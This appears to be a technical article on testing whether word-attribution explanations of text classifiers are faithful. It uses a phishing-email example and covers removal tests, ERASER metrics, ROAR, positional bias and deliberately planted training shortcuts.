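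Suppose the model quotes "verify" and "password" from the invented email. Removing them lowers the phishing score by 0.80, from 0.90 to 0.10. The average drop over all 15 ways to remove two of the six words is 0.11, so the quotation does far better than chance. If the model quotes "by Friday" instead, removing those words doesn't lower the score, which is worse than chance. *ICE* found that explanations did worse than random baselines in a third of the settings it tested.

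Without the random copies, a result is hard to interpret. In Patil's study, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.8% after removing the words that most supported a news article's label, according to the linear classifier, and 85.4% after removing random words. It misclassified 276 articles only when the supporting words were removed and 230 only when random words were removed, a difference of 46 out of more than 7,000 articles. The supporting words came from the linear classifier and not from DeepSeek-R1's explanations, but removing quotations could easily give an equally small difference.

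For a fairer comparison, the random words should also come from the email's other nouns and verbs. Models tend to quote nouns and verbs, and removing those damages an email more than removing "the" and "of". If the interface returns only labels, the model has to classify each copy several times.

A good quotation can look bad when the rest of the email repeats the same evidence, just as redundant words lower leave-one-out scores. If removing the quoted words changes nothing, the analyst can ask the model for another quotation from the shortened email, remove that too, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds. The copies with random words removed must lose the same total number of words, because almost any phishing email will stop looking like phishing if enough of it is missing.

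## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The removal test for a model's own quotations works just as well for word scores from LIME, integrated gradients or any other attribution method. If the scores are faithful, removing the top-ranked words should lower the target score much more than removing other words. The test meets Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement that no human judgement be involved. Free-text reasons need other measures, such as simulatability gain or CC-SHAP.

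### Deletion and insertion curves

An analyst draws a deletion curve by removing words one at a time, highest-scoring first, and recording the target score after each removal. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the words back in the same order. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early. The average height of each curve summarizes it as a single number.

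The table shows deletion curves for "Please verify your password by Friday" under three rankings.

| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "verify" and "password" first | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Random order, on average | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| "verify" and "password" last | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

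Lower averages are better for deletion. The insertion averages for the same rankings are 0.77, 0.60 and 0.31, and there higher is better.

The shape of the curve can also suggest that words are redundant. In the first row, removing "verify" barely changes the score, but also removing "password" makes it drop sharply. An analyst who stopped after removing one word would have thought the ranking was poor.

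Some researchers count label changes instead of measuring the score, which makes higher figures better for deletion and lower figures better for insertion, the reverse of the score-based measures. Huang and Chan do this in steps of 5% of the tokens. In their results on Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients averaged 0.245 for deletion, barely better than 0.231 for random scores, but did clearly better for insertion, with 0.153 against 0.213.

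### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

People usually see a few highlighted words, not a ranking of the whole email. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, propose two measures for a set of words r taken from a text x:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Here f is the probability of the category that the model predicted for the full text. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words should lower f. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the words alone should give nearly the same f as the full text.

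| Words tested | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| "verify" and "password" | 0.80 | 0 | The score depends on these words, and they are enough to produce it |
| "verify" | 0.10 | 0.10 | The word is nearly enough alone, but something else in the email can replace it |
| "by Friday" | 0 | 0.80 | The words have no effect |
| The whole email | 0.80 | 0 | Nothing, because the set leaves no words out |

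The two measures are most useful together. The low sufficiency score shows that "verify" matters, even though its comprehensiveness is only 0.10. If the classifier needed both words to detect phishing, "verify" would instead score 0.80 on both measures, because neither the email without "verify" nor "verify" alone would look like phishing.

In the last row, highlighting every word gets the same scores as highlighting the right two words, so explanations can be compared fairly only if they highlight the same number of words.

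For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also include random scores, averaged over ten runs. These are their results for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews:

| Scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
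| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both tests in six of the seven datasets, though it may have had an advantage because it gets its scores by removing words, as the tests do. It agreed with people the least, apart from the random scores. The random scores are essential for interpreting the others. On a fact-checking dataset, for example, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, only slightly above the 0.034 for random scores. DeYoung and colleagues regard the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

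### Lost evidence or damaged text

These tests share a weakness with the methods they check. Deleting part of a document leaves unfamiliar text, so the classifier's score may fall because the text is damaged rather than because the evidence is gone. A classifier can also stay confident about text that no longer means anything.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the second problem with a procedure called input reduction. It repeatedly removes the least important word, according to the gradient, for as long as the prediction stays the same. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. When the procedure had cut the question down to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91.

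This case was not rare. Questions about passages shrank to 2.3 words on average. In a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the second sentence shrank to 1.5 words. People couldn't do the tasks with what was left. Their score on the questions about passages fell from 81 to 32. When they had to choose between a reduced question and one with words removed at random, they split almost evenly.

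By the sufficiency formula, "did" scores 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the 0 it would score if the model were equally confident with the full question. The score correctly reflects that the model gives the same answer when "did" is all that remains of the question, but it doesn't show that the model used "did" to answer the full question. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to the model's overconfidence when given meaningless input. They fine-tuned the models to be unsure about reduced texts, which left accuracy almost unchanged and raised the average length of the reduced questions to 5.0 words.

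They also tracked the leave-one-out scores during a reduction. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, although only the lowest-ranked word had been removed in between. Anyone drawing a deletion curve therefore has to decide whether to rank the words once or rerank them after every removal. Reranking takes more computation, but it accounts for redundant words whose scores rise when their substitutes are removed.

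These models predate BERT, and newer ones may behave differently. It is easy to check a classifier for the same fault by reducing a few dozen emails and reading what is left.

### Retraining the classifier on damaged text

Removing parts of an input can lower a model's accuracy because evidence is lost or because the model isn't used to inputs with gaps. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to separate these effects. It removes the parts that an explanation ranks highest from every example, trains a new model on what remains, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals. The new model has seen gaps throughout its training, so they shouldn't confuse it. If accuracy falls further than with random removals, the removed parts carried information the model needed.

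Redundancy can make a good explanation look bad here too. Suppose the top-ranked word in "The movie is great. I really liked it." is "great". Once it is masked, a retrained model can use "liked" instead. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) therefore recomputes the scores after each round of masking, so that "liked" moves up the ranking and is masked next. The result is a percentage, where 0% means that masking the top-ranked words did no more harm to performance than masking random words, and 100% would mean that the first words masked contained all the useful information.

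No method was best in every test. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored 35% on film reviews and plain gradients scored 25%. On an artificial question-answering task, plain gradients scored 34% and integrated gradients scored −28%, which is worse than random. So a published result for one classifier is a poor guide to which method suits another.

Retraining has other drawbacks. It can leak the labels, because the scores that determine which words are masked are calculated for the correct category. If the software masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any "bad" still visible becomes a sign of a positive review, and accuracy can go up. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test also favours blurry attributions. For a developer, the main drawback is that ROAR tests newly trained models, so it can't show whether an explanation is true of the phishing filter now in use.

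In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) avoid repeated retraining by preparing the classifier for masked text during fine-tuning. They leave half of each batch of documents intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. Deletion tests can then run directly on the finished classifier. Hase and colleagues had a similar idea earlier but masked a fixed number of tokens. Madsen and colleagues also check statistically whether the classifier's internal numbers look normal on the masked text.

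Some language models may get this property from their ordinary training. Steerling-8B learns to write by filling in masked tokens. Its developers, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that this gives it a learned representation of "no information at this position". This could help someone choosing a new model, but not someone who has to explain a classifier trained without masks.

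### Controlling how much text remains

Another group of tests removes tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. In the version Huang and Chan examined, a token with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying, and the software replaces the embeddings of removed tokens with zeros. It then compares the model's output probabilities with those for the full prompt. A second version reverses the chances, so high-scoring tokens are usually removed. The two versions are softer forms of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, except that higher values are better for both.

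Huang and Chan noticed that methods with higher average scores keep more text. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept about 80 tokens and integrated gradients kept about 18. Because they left more of the review in place, the random scores did much better on the sufficiency test (0.132 against 0.089), even though they contain no information about the model.

Their correction raises every score s to a power α, chosen so that the average chance of staying equals a fixed value π:

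(1/m) × sum of sᵢ^α = π, for a prompt of m tokens

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 have an average of 0.45. To reach a π of 0.60, α must be 0.5, which changes the scores to 0.90 and 0.30. Their order stays the same, but every method now keeps the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples at each, and average the results.

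With this control, random scores did clearly worse than the real methods on the sufficiency test, averaging 0.51 on Llama 3.1 70B, while every real method got between 0.59 and 0.62. On the comprehensiveness test, however, random scores averaged 0.377 on the same model, ahead of integrated gradients at 0.366 and gradient times input at 0.372. On single sentences from film reviews, random scores ranked first among the nine sets of scores on one of the two smaller models and second on the other.

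Removing almost any word from a single sentence may do so much damage that the choice of word hardly matters. The control equalises the amount of missing text, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that it doesn't make the remaining text natural. They found that most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. They can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or the methods put the top few words in the wrong order.

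Grad-ELLM, the attribution method the Grad-ELLM paper introduces, had the best average on the comprehensiveness test for all three models. However, the number of layers it uses was tuned separately for each model and dataset, using results from these same tests. The other methods mostly ran with default settings, so some of Grad-ELLM's lead may come from tuning.

### Stability

An explanation that passes a removal test once can still change for no good reason. Three kinds of repetition are useful, and each tests something different.

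If a method such as LIME gives different explanations when run twice on the same email, the difference is noise in the explanation, since neither the email nor the classifier has changed.

Harmless rewording, such as changing "Please" to "Kindly" in the invented email, shouldn't alter the scores of "verify" and "password". This test is harder to interpret with a real classifier. For example, *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* ran LIME with 1,000 copies, PartitionSHAP with 500 model runs and integrated gradients with 100 steps on a fake security alert that threatens to close "your account" unless the reader confirms "your identity". It then repeated this on two hand-edited versions of the alert, each with a few misspellings and one important word missing.

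For an ordinary DistilBERT classifier, "your" was the only word that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all listed in their top ten for the original email. LIME and integrated gradients also both listed "to", "actions" and "team", but their scores for each of these words had opposite signs. The study trained a second classifier to withstand misspellings, and the table gives the scores for "your" for both classifiers. SHAP and integrated gradients score the word's two occurrences separately.

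| Classifier and email | Phishing score | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.14, 0.13 |
| Ordinary, first edit | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.04, 0.02 | −0.49 (other not in top ten) |
| Ordinary, second edit | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.07, 0.01 | Not in top ten |
| Robust, original | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.07, 0.04 | 0.82, 0.64 |
| Robust, first edit | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.10, 0.04 | 0.82, 0.63 |
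| Robust, second edit | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.08, 0.02 | 1.00, 0.78 |

With the ordinary classifier, the phishing score fell by only 0.03 after the first edit, but LIME's score for "your" rose almost eightfold and integrated gradients changed sign. LIME's increase may be correct, because the edit removed "security" and turned "account" into "acc0unt", which left the classifier with fewer other clues to rely on. The change of sign is more suspicious, because LIME and SHAP still counted the word as evidence of phishing. Deleting both occurrences of "your" from the edited email would show whether their removal lowers the phishing score, as LIME and SHAP suggest, or raises it, as integrated gradients suggests.

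Misspellings that corrupted 20% of the characters in the test emails cut this classifier's accuracy from 98.0% to 54.5%, and the robust classifier's from 98.1% to 93.2%. An explanation that stayed the same while the classifier's behaviour changed would be wrong. The study reports no stability measure and compares explanations for only one email and its two copies, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

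Two classifiers trained on the same data with different random seeds may be equally accurate but rely on different words, so their explanations can differ and each still be faithful to its own classifier. If "Friday" ranks high in only one of five retrained classifiers, the ranking may be an accident of that training run, whereas a high ranking in all five more likely comes from the data. The phishing study used a single seed.

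Seeds also affect conclusions about attribution methods. In retraining tests by Madsen and colleagues, which used five seeds, the 95% interval for plain gradients on film reviews was 23% to 29%. For gradient times input on medical notes about anemia, it was −14% to 32%, so a single run could have made the method look either useful or worse than random.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

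*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods can be no better than guessing for answering certain questions.

The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear, in the theorem's sense, if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Plain gradients, leave-one-out and LIME lack at least one, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, although they can fail in other ways.

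The questions are about what happens when one feature changes slightly from its value in the actual input and the others stay the same. For example, would raising the feature raise the output? Does the output respond to the feature at all? People ask the first question when they want to change a decision, and the second when they suspect the model is relying on a shortcut.

"No better than guessing" has a specific meaning. Suppose someone looks only at the attribution and answers yes or no to "Does the output respond to this feature?" Sensitivity is the chance of a correct "yes", taken for the model where that chance is lowest. Specificity is the same for a correct "no". The theorem proves that:

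specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "yes" achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination for every model in a sufficiently varied class, which includes ordinary neural networks. This doesn't mean SHAP is wrong half the time about a particular phishing filter.

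Attribution scores that satisfy completeness also depend on the model's behaviour far from the input. If a model has a single feature, and its output is 0.10 at the baseline and 0.90 at the actual input, completeness requires the feature's score to equal the difference, 0.80. But the output could still be rising at the actual input, or it could have peaked earlier and be falling. The score is 0.80 in both cases, so it can't show whether raising the feature further would increase the output.

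The proof assumes features with a continuous range, or at least more than a few possible values, so it doesn't directly cover a word that is either present or absent. The same difficulty still arises in the invented email. Here are three classifiers that all give the full email 0.90 and the email without "verify" and "password" 0.10:

| Score with only one of the two words | Shapley value of "verify" | Fall in score if "verify" goes |
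|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Deleting "verify" and running the classifier once more shows what the deletion does, which nobody could tell from the Shapley value. The theorem limits only what people can infer from the attribution, and this test does not use the attribution.

Direct testing takes many runs when a question covers many possible changes. If a tenth of the possible replacements for a word would change the category, 22 random tries have a 90% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). For continuous features, Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten pixels of a watermark, where a reliable test takes about 20,000 runs. The result also applies only to the question tested.

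A worst-case proof doesn't show how SHAP and integrated gradients perform on ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, though they didn't test text. Both methods performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

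*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features to address it. In the invented email, a score of 0.80 for "verify" and "password" as a pair would exactly match the effect of removing both words.

### A minimum test set

Before relying on an attribution method, a developer can test it on the classifier in use with a few hundred documents:

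1. **Match the number of words.** Fix the number in advance, such as the top two words or the top 10%, and use it for every method.
2. **Include a random-words control.** For each document, remove the same number of random words, and repeat this about ten times. Do the same for keeping words. In the invented email, keeping only "verify" and "password" costs nothing, while keeping an average pair lowers the score by 0.37.
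3. **Use many documents.** Include every category, along with some of the classifier's mistakes. If the advantage over random words varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.30, the 95% margin of error is about 0.13 for 20 documents and 0.04 for 200.
4. **Report the spread.** Give the margin of error and the share of documents where the method did no better than random words. For methods that use random sampling, add the variation between runs.

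Repeating the test with a different kind of edit from the one that produced the scores is also worthwhile. For example, if the method deleted words, the developer can replace them with natural alternatives. The developer can also plant a shortcut in the training data, so that they know which word the explanation should highlight.

A developer might report the result like this: "On 200 emails, removing the explanation's top two words lowered the phishing score by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.08 for two random words. The difference was 0.27 ± 0.04. In 38 emails, removing the top two words lowered the score no more than removing two random ones." Those 38 emails are worth reading first, because the explanation may be wrong or the rest of the email may repeat the same evidence.

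## Telling a spurious token from a faulty explanation

Suppose a phishing filter flags an email, and the highest word score goes to the name "Marta" in the last line. The top word could just as easily have been a comma or part of a legal footer. The classifier may have learned something foolish, or the attribution method may be wrong, and the highlighted email looks the same either way. There are four possible causes:

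- **The classifier relies on a spurious token.** Marta works in IT and forwarded most of the phishing emails in the training data, so her name appears in them. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, contrast such tokens with genuine ones, such as "excellent" in a film review, which do affect the correct label.
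- **The token is real evidence in this email.** Marta is the chief executive, and criminals often sign her name to requests for money.
- **The method favours such tokens.** It would give a high score to a name, or to the last word, whatever the classifier did.
- **The effect belongs to a combination.** The name matters only next to "urgent payment", and the method gave it most of the credit.

### Tests that separate the causes

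Editing the email, and other emails like it, gives a different pattern of results for each cause.

| Cause | Remove or replace the token | Insert it into safe emails | Repeat without the other high-scoring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious token | Score falls | Score rises, though the emails are still safe | Token still has an effect |
| Real evidence | Score falls | Score rises mainly where a careful reader would also become suspicious | Depends on the email |
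| Bias in the method | No change | No change | No change |
| Combination | Score may or may not fall | Score rises only if the right other words are there | Effect grows, shrinks or disappears |

A method that ranked "Friday" first in "Please verify your password by Friday" would be wrong, because that word never affects the score.

Redundant words have to be tested in pairs. Four runs of the classifier are enough to measure how far two words depend on each other:

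interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

Here f is best measured in log odds, because the result is then exactly 0 for a linear classifier. For "verify" and "password" the result is 2.20 − 1.39 − 1.39 − 2.20 = −2.78. A negative result means either word can partly replace the other. If the classifier needed both words, the result would be about +4.4.

Measuring the classifier alone can't distinguish a spurious token from real evidence, because the score depends on the token in both cases. Someone has to decide what the correct label would be. If adding "Thanks, Marta" to an ordinary meeting invitation makes the filter classify it as phishing, the filter is using the name as a shortcut in that email, even if the name is a reasonable warning sign in a request for money.

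Chew and colleagues offer a check that doesn't use attribution. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "movie" was negative, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. Before fine-tuning, the words with the closest internal representations to "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed". To measure this drift, Chew and colleagues used a second classifier to score how positive the 100 nearest words were before and after fine-tuning. The average change was 67.4 percentage points for "movie" but 0.03 for "film", which they had not used to filter the reviews. When they fine-tuned on an unfiltered sample of reviews, the change for "movie" was 0.09.

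The second classifier had learned from unbiased data, and a developer who suspects a shortcut may not have such data. The score could also flag a useful word. For example, "invoice" might well drift towards other billing words when a model learns to recognise billing emails, and that drift would not need correcting.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Attribution methods often disagree about the words that worry a developer. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence from a film review in which four methods scored the word "eastwood" differently, though all were explaining the same BERT prediction. Gradient length gave it the highest score of any word, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. Some of this disagreement may be only apparent, since gradient length has no sign, and a name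 that counts strongly against the category could rank first by gradient length and last by a signed method. But a developer still couldn't tell from these scores whether names affected the classifier.

To find out which methods to trust, Bastings and colleagues built classifiers whose shortcuts they already knew:

1. They chose a rule based on special tokens that didn't occur in the original data.
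2. They sampled real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule. Adding these texts made each dataset 20% larger.
3. They trained one model on the mixed data and another of the same architecture on the original data.
4. They tested both models on new texts that all contained the shortcut.
5. They computed attributions for the model trained on the mixed data and counted how often the planted tokens came top.

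They used three kinds of rule. The simplest used a single token, with "#0" for label 0 and "#1" for label 1. In the "token in context" rule, these tokens determined the label only if a third special token was also present. In the "ordered pair" rule, both tokens were present and whichever came first determined the label. For the last two rules, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone wouldn't determine the label.

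The fourth step establishes the correct answer. The models trained on mixed data averaged more than 99.9% accuracy on the texts with shortcuts, and none scored below 99.7%. The models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. Nothing else in those texts could predict the labels, so the models trained on mixed data must have used the planted tokens. Their average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the shortcut.

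The main measure was precision, the share of the top-scoring tokens that were planted. It counted the top one or two tokens, matching the number the rule used. The table gives results for short film reviews and for Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. LSTM is an older recurrent network. LIME used 3,000 copies of each text with some words replaced by an "unknown word" token, and integrated gradients explained the logit.

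| Model and method | Reviews, single token | Reviews, in context | Reviews, ordered pair | Toxicity, single token | Toxicity, in context | Toxicity, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
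| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

For BERT, gradient length was clearly best. It reached 0.99 or more on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule. The nine include a third dataset of long film reviews, where its lowest result was 0.87. For the LSTM, integrated gradients beat gradient length in every column of the table. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have connections that pass information straight through.

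A method that finds a single token may still miss part of a longer rule. LIME's 0.59 on toxicity means it often ranked one of the two tokens near the top and the other much lower. On average, a reader would have had to read down to the 77th-ranked token to see both. Someone investigating "3 out of 10" in a review might see only "3" and conclude that the number alone was the shortcut.

### Settings that change the result

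Some of the largest differences came from settings that few people look at. Gradient length and gradient mean are computed from the same 768 derivatives per token, but on single tokens in short reviews with BERT, precision was 0.99 for the length and 0.41 for the mean. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found planted tokens in the same dataset only 12% to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the use of the mean.

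The choice of baseline had a similar effect on integrated gradients. On single tokens in short reviews, precision was 0.29 with a baseline of zeros, 0.71 with mask tokens and 0.79 with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space at the end of a text. When the rule was an ordered pair, however, padding tokens scored 0.14 and mask tokens 0.71. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the mask result for single tokens from 0.71 to 0.48. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

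LIME's precision depended on how it removed words from the input. For the token-in-context shortcut in short reviews, precision was 0.88 when LIME replaced words with the unknown-word token, 0.62 when it used the mask token and 0.63 when it deleted them. Bastings and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning adjusts the unknown-word token but never uses the mask token.

If masking pushes the classifier towards one category, correcting its output may help. Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and fit a linear formula, W × logits + b, that makes the category for a masked text match the category for the full text as often as possible. They recommend a separate formula for each proportion of masked words, because the bias varies with the amount of missing text. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations did better on the sufficiency test after this correction.

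The correction formula learns to restore the original category even when masking has removed the real evidence, so it could also hide a true effect. It seems most useful as a check on the uncorrected ranking. If "Marta" ranks first before the correction and twentieth after it, the masking probably caused the high rank.

### Newer models and more natural shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple token shortcuts in BERT. They based this advice on one training run per model and on artificial tokens such as "#0", and both architectures they tested are now old. Their test remains more useful than their ranking of methods.

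Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted something more natural in GPT-2, an early model of the type that writes text from left to right. They replaced actors' names in film reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. About 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name. The same test reviews then appeared with different names:

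| Correct label | Accuracy with original name | With "positive" actor | With "negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

Swapping one name lowered accuracy by about 30 points or more whenever the new name was associated with the wrong label. When 1% of the training reviews contained planted names, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Planting names in only 0.1% of the reviews still had a clear effect, so a company with 50,000 training emails might have a problem with a name that occurs in only 50 of them. Even a name that appeared with its label just 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points.

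Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the scores for planted names with those for random names in the same reviews. LIME and a new method both separated the two groups better than integrated gradients did. The new method traces the output of certain attention heads (the separate sets of attention weights in each layer) back to the tokens they read. It needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

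In a model that processes text from left to right, a final period can collect information from the whole sentence. A method that scores internal positions may then highlight the period, although the mark itself contributed nothing. Deleting the period wouldn't show whether this happened, because the information might simply collect at another token. A better test is to keep the period and change the words before it. If the period's score changes too, it probably reflected the sentence rather than the punctuation.

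Evidence from other generative models gives little reason to assume that gradients work as well on them as on BERT. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) tested several methods on prompts that included distracting text. Gradient and attention methods got negative scores for picking out the tokens that mattered, while HETA scored at least 4.2. Huang and Chan also found weak results for gradients on Llama and Mistral, although HETA's developers ran the test that favored it.

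### Preferences for certain words and positions

An explanation method can favour a comma even when there is nothing to explain. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on random sequences of 20 periods and commas with random labels. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance. Across a thousand test sequences, an unbiased method should therefore give its top score to each of the 20 positions about equally often, and to periods about as often as commas.

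One experiment trained ten copies each of BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, and measured how far the top scores were from being evenly spread across positions, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (the maximum distance).

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
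| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |

On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favored the first mark. Averaging gradients along the path without multiplying by the input gave a more even spread (0.11 and 0.16), but on ModernBERT it chose periods more often than commas. Across three artificial datasets, explanations of ModernBERT tended to show less preference for positions but more for particular words or marks, so the newer model wasn't less biased overall.

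Plain gradients do badly here, although they found nearly every planted token in BERT. The two results are compatible because the planted tokens had a very strong effect, while these classifiers had learned nothing useful. Gradients may highlight a strong shortcut if there is one and otherwise the first word, so a high score on "Dear" or "Hello" is hard to interpret.

Kamp and colleagues argue that the explanation methods must cause some of the bias, since they would all show the same preference if it came only from the model. They also found that, for position, the method that differed most from the others was always the one furthest from an even spread, and they suggest that an outlier may be less reliable. The pattern is partly arithmetic, though, because if most methods are fairly even, the least even one will also be the outlier. Agreement between methods doesn't prove they are right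 either, since LIME and SHAP both remove words and can make the same mistake.

The usual removal tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, did not reveal the problem. Both were close to 0 for every method because removing marks has little effect on a classifier that has learned nothing.

A second experiment used real sentences and classifiers that did learn the task. Each text contained three sentences that all described a cause and effect, or three that didn't, and the researchers tested all six orders. If position didn't matter, an explanation's top word should fall in each position a third of the time. For BERT, it was in the last sentence more often than that, especially in texts without causes. BERT itself may give more weight to the last of three equally good sentences, so this result is weaker evidence against the explanation methods than the periods and commas are.

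Larger models can show more extreme position preferences. *RIFT* (2026) examined attention flow, which follows attention weights through a model's layers. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts, so the ranking contained almost no information about the text. The paper's own method did much better. Its rank correlations with the measured effect of replacing tokens were 0.52 to 0.68, but its top word could still easily be wrong.

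A simple check is to reorder the document's sentences and score the words again. If the new first word gets the top score, the explanation method or the model is responding to position. If "Marta" still gets the top score in its new position, the name itself is more likely to matter.

### Shortcuts that no highlight reveals

The opposite failure is harder to notice. The classifier uses a shortcut, but the highlighted words look fine because the shortcut isn't a word.

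An explanation that scores individual words can hide the effect of length. Suppose a filter has learned that short emails are phishing. Deleting any word shortens the email and slightly raises the phishing score, so every word gets a small score in favour of "safe" and none stands out. The explanation can also hide the effect of formatting if the tool shows plain text but the classifier received the line breaks and HTML codes.

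Even a correct attribution doesn't show whether word order matters. In the ordered-pair test, gradient length identified both planted tokens in BERT almost every time, but the highlights would look much the same if the order didn't matter. Finding out whether the model uses the order would require swapping the two tokens and checking whether its prediction changes.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, tested shortcuts based on style. They had Llama 2 70B rewrite short texts labelled with emotions in formal or casual language, so that formal writing went with stronger emotions in the training data. They also made a version with Shakespeare's style in place of formal language and Hemingway's in place of casual language. They tested the models on texts with the same pattern and on texts with it reversed. The figures are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores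 for each category.

| Model and style | Same pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, formal or casual | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| BERT, Shakespeare or Hemingway | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B, formal or casual | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B, Shakespeare or Hemingway | 0.57 | 0.20 |

The planted pattern was very strong, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting may have changed the correct label of some texts. Still, the newer model was clearly susceptible to the pattern. The researchers think better language skills may even help a model pick up subtle shortcuts.

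Their SHAP results cover only shortcuts that are specific words or phrases. In restaurant and business reviews where "honestly" was correlated with high ratings, the word had an average SHAP score of 1.58 for the top rating in BERT, while other words averaged about −0.01. When the shortcut could be any of 15 similar phrases, such as "to be honest", its average score fell to 0.33. A casual style is spread over the whole text, so each word's share of the score could easily be too small to notice.

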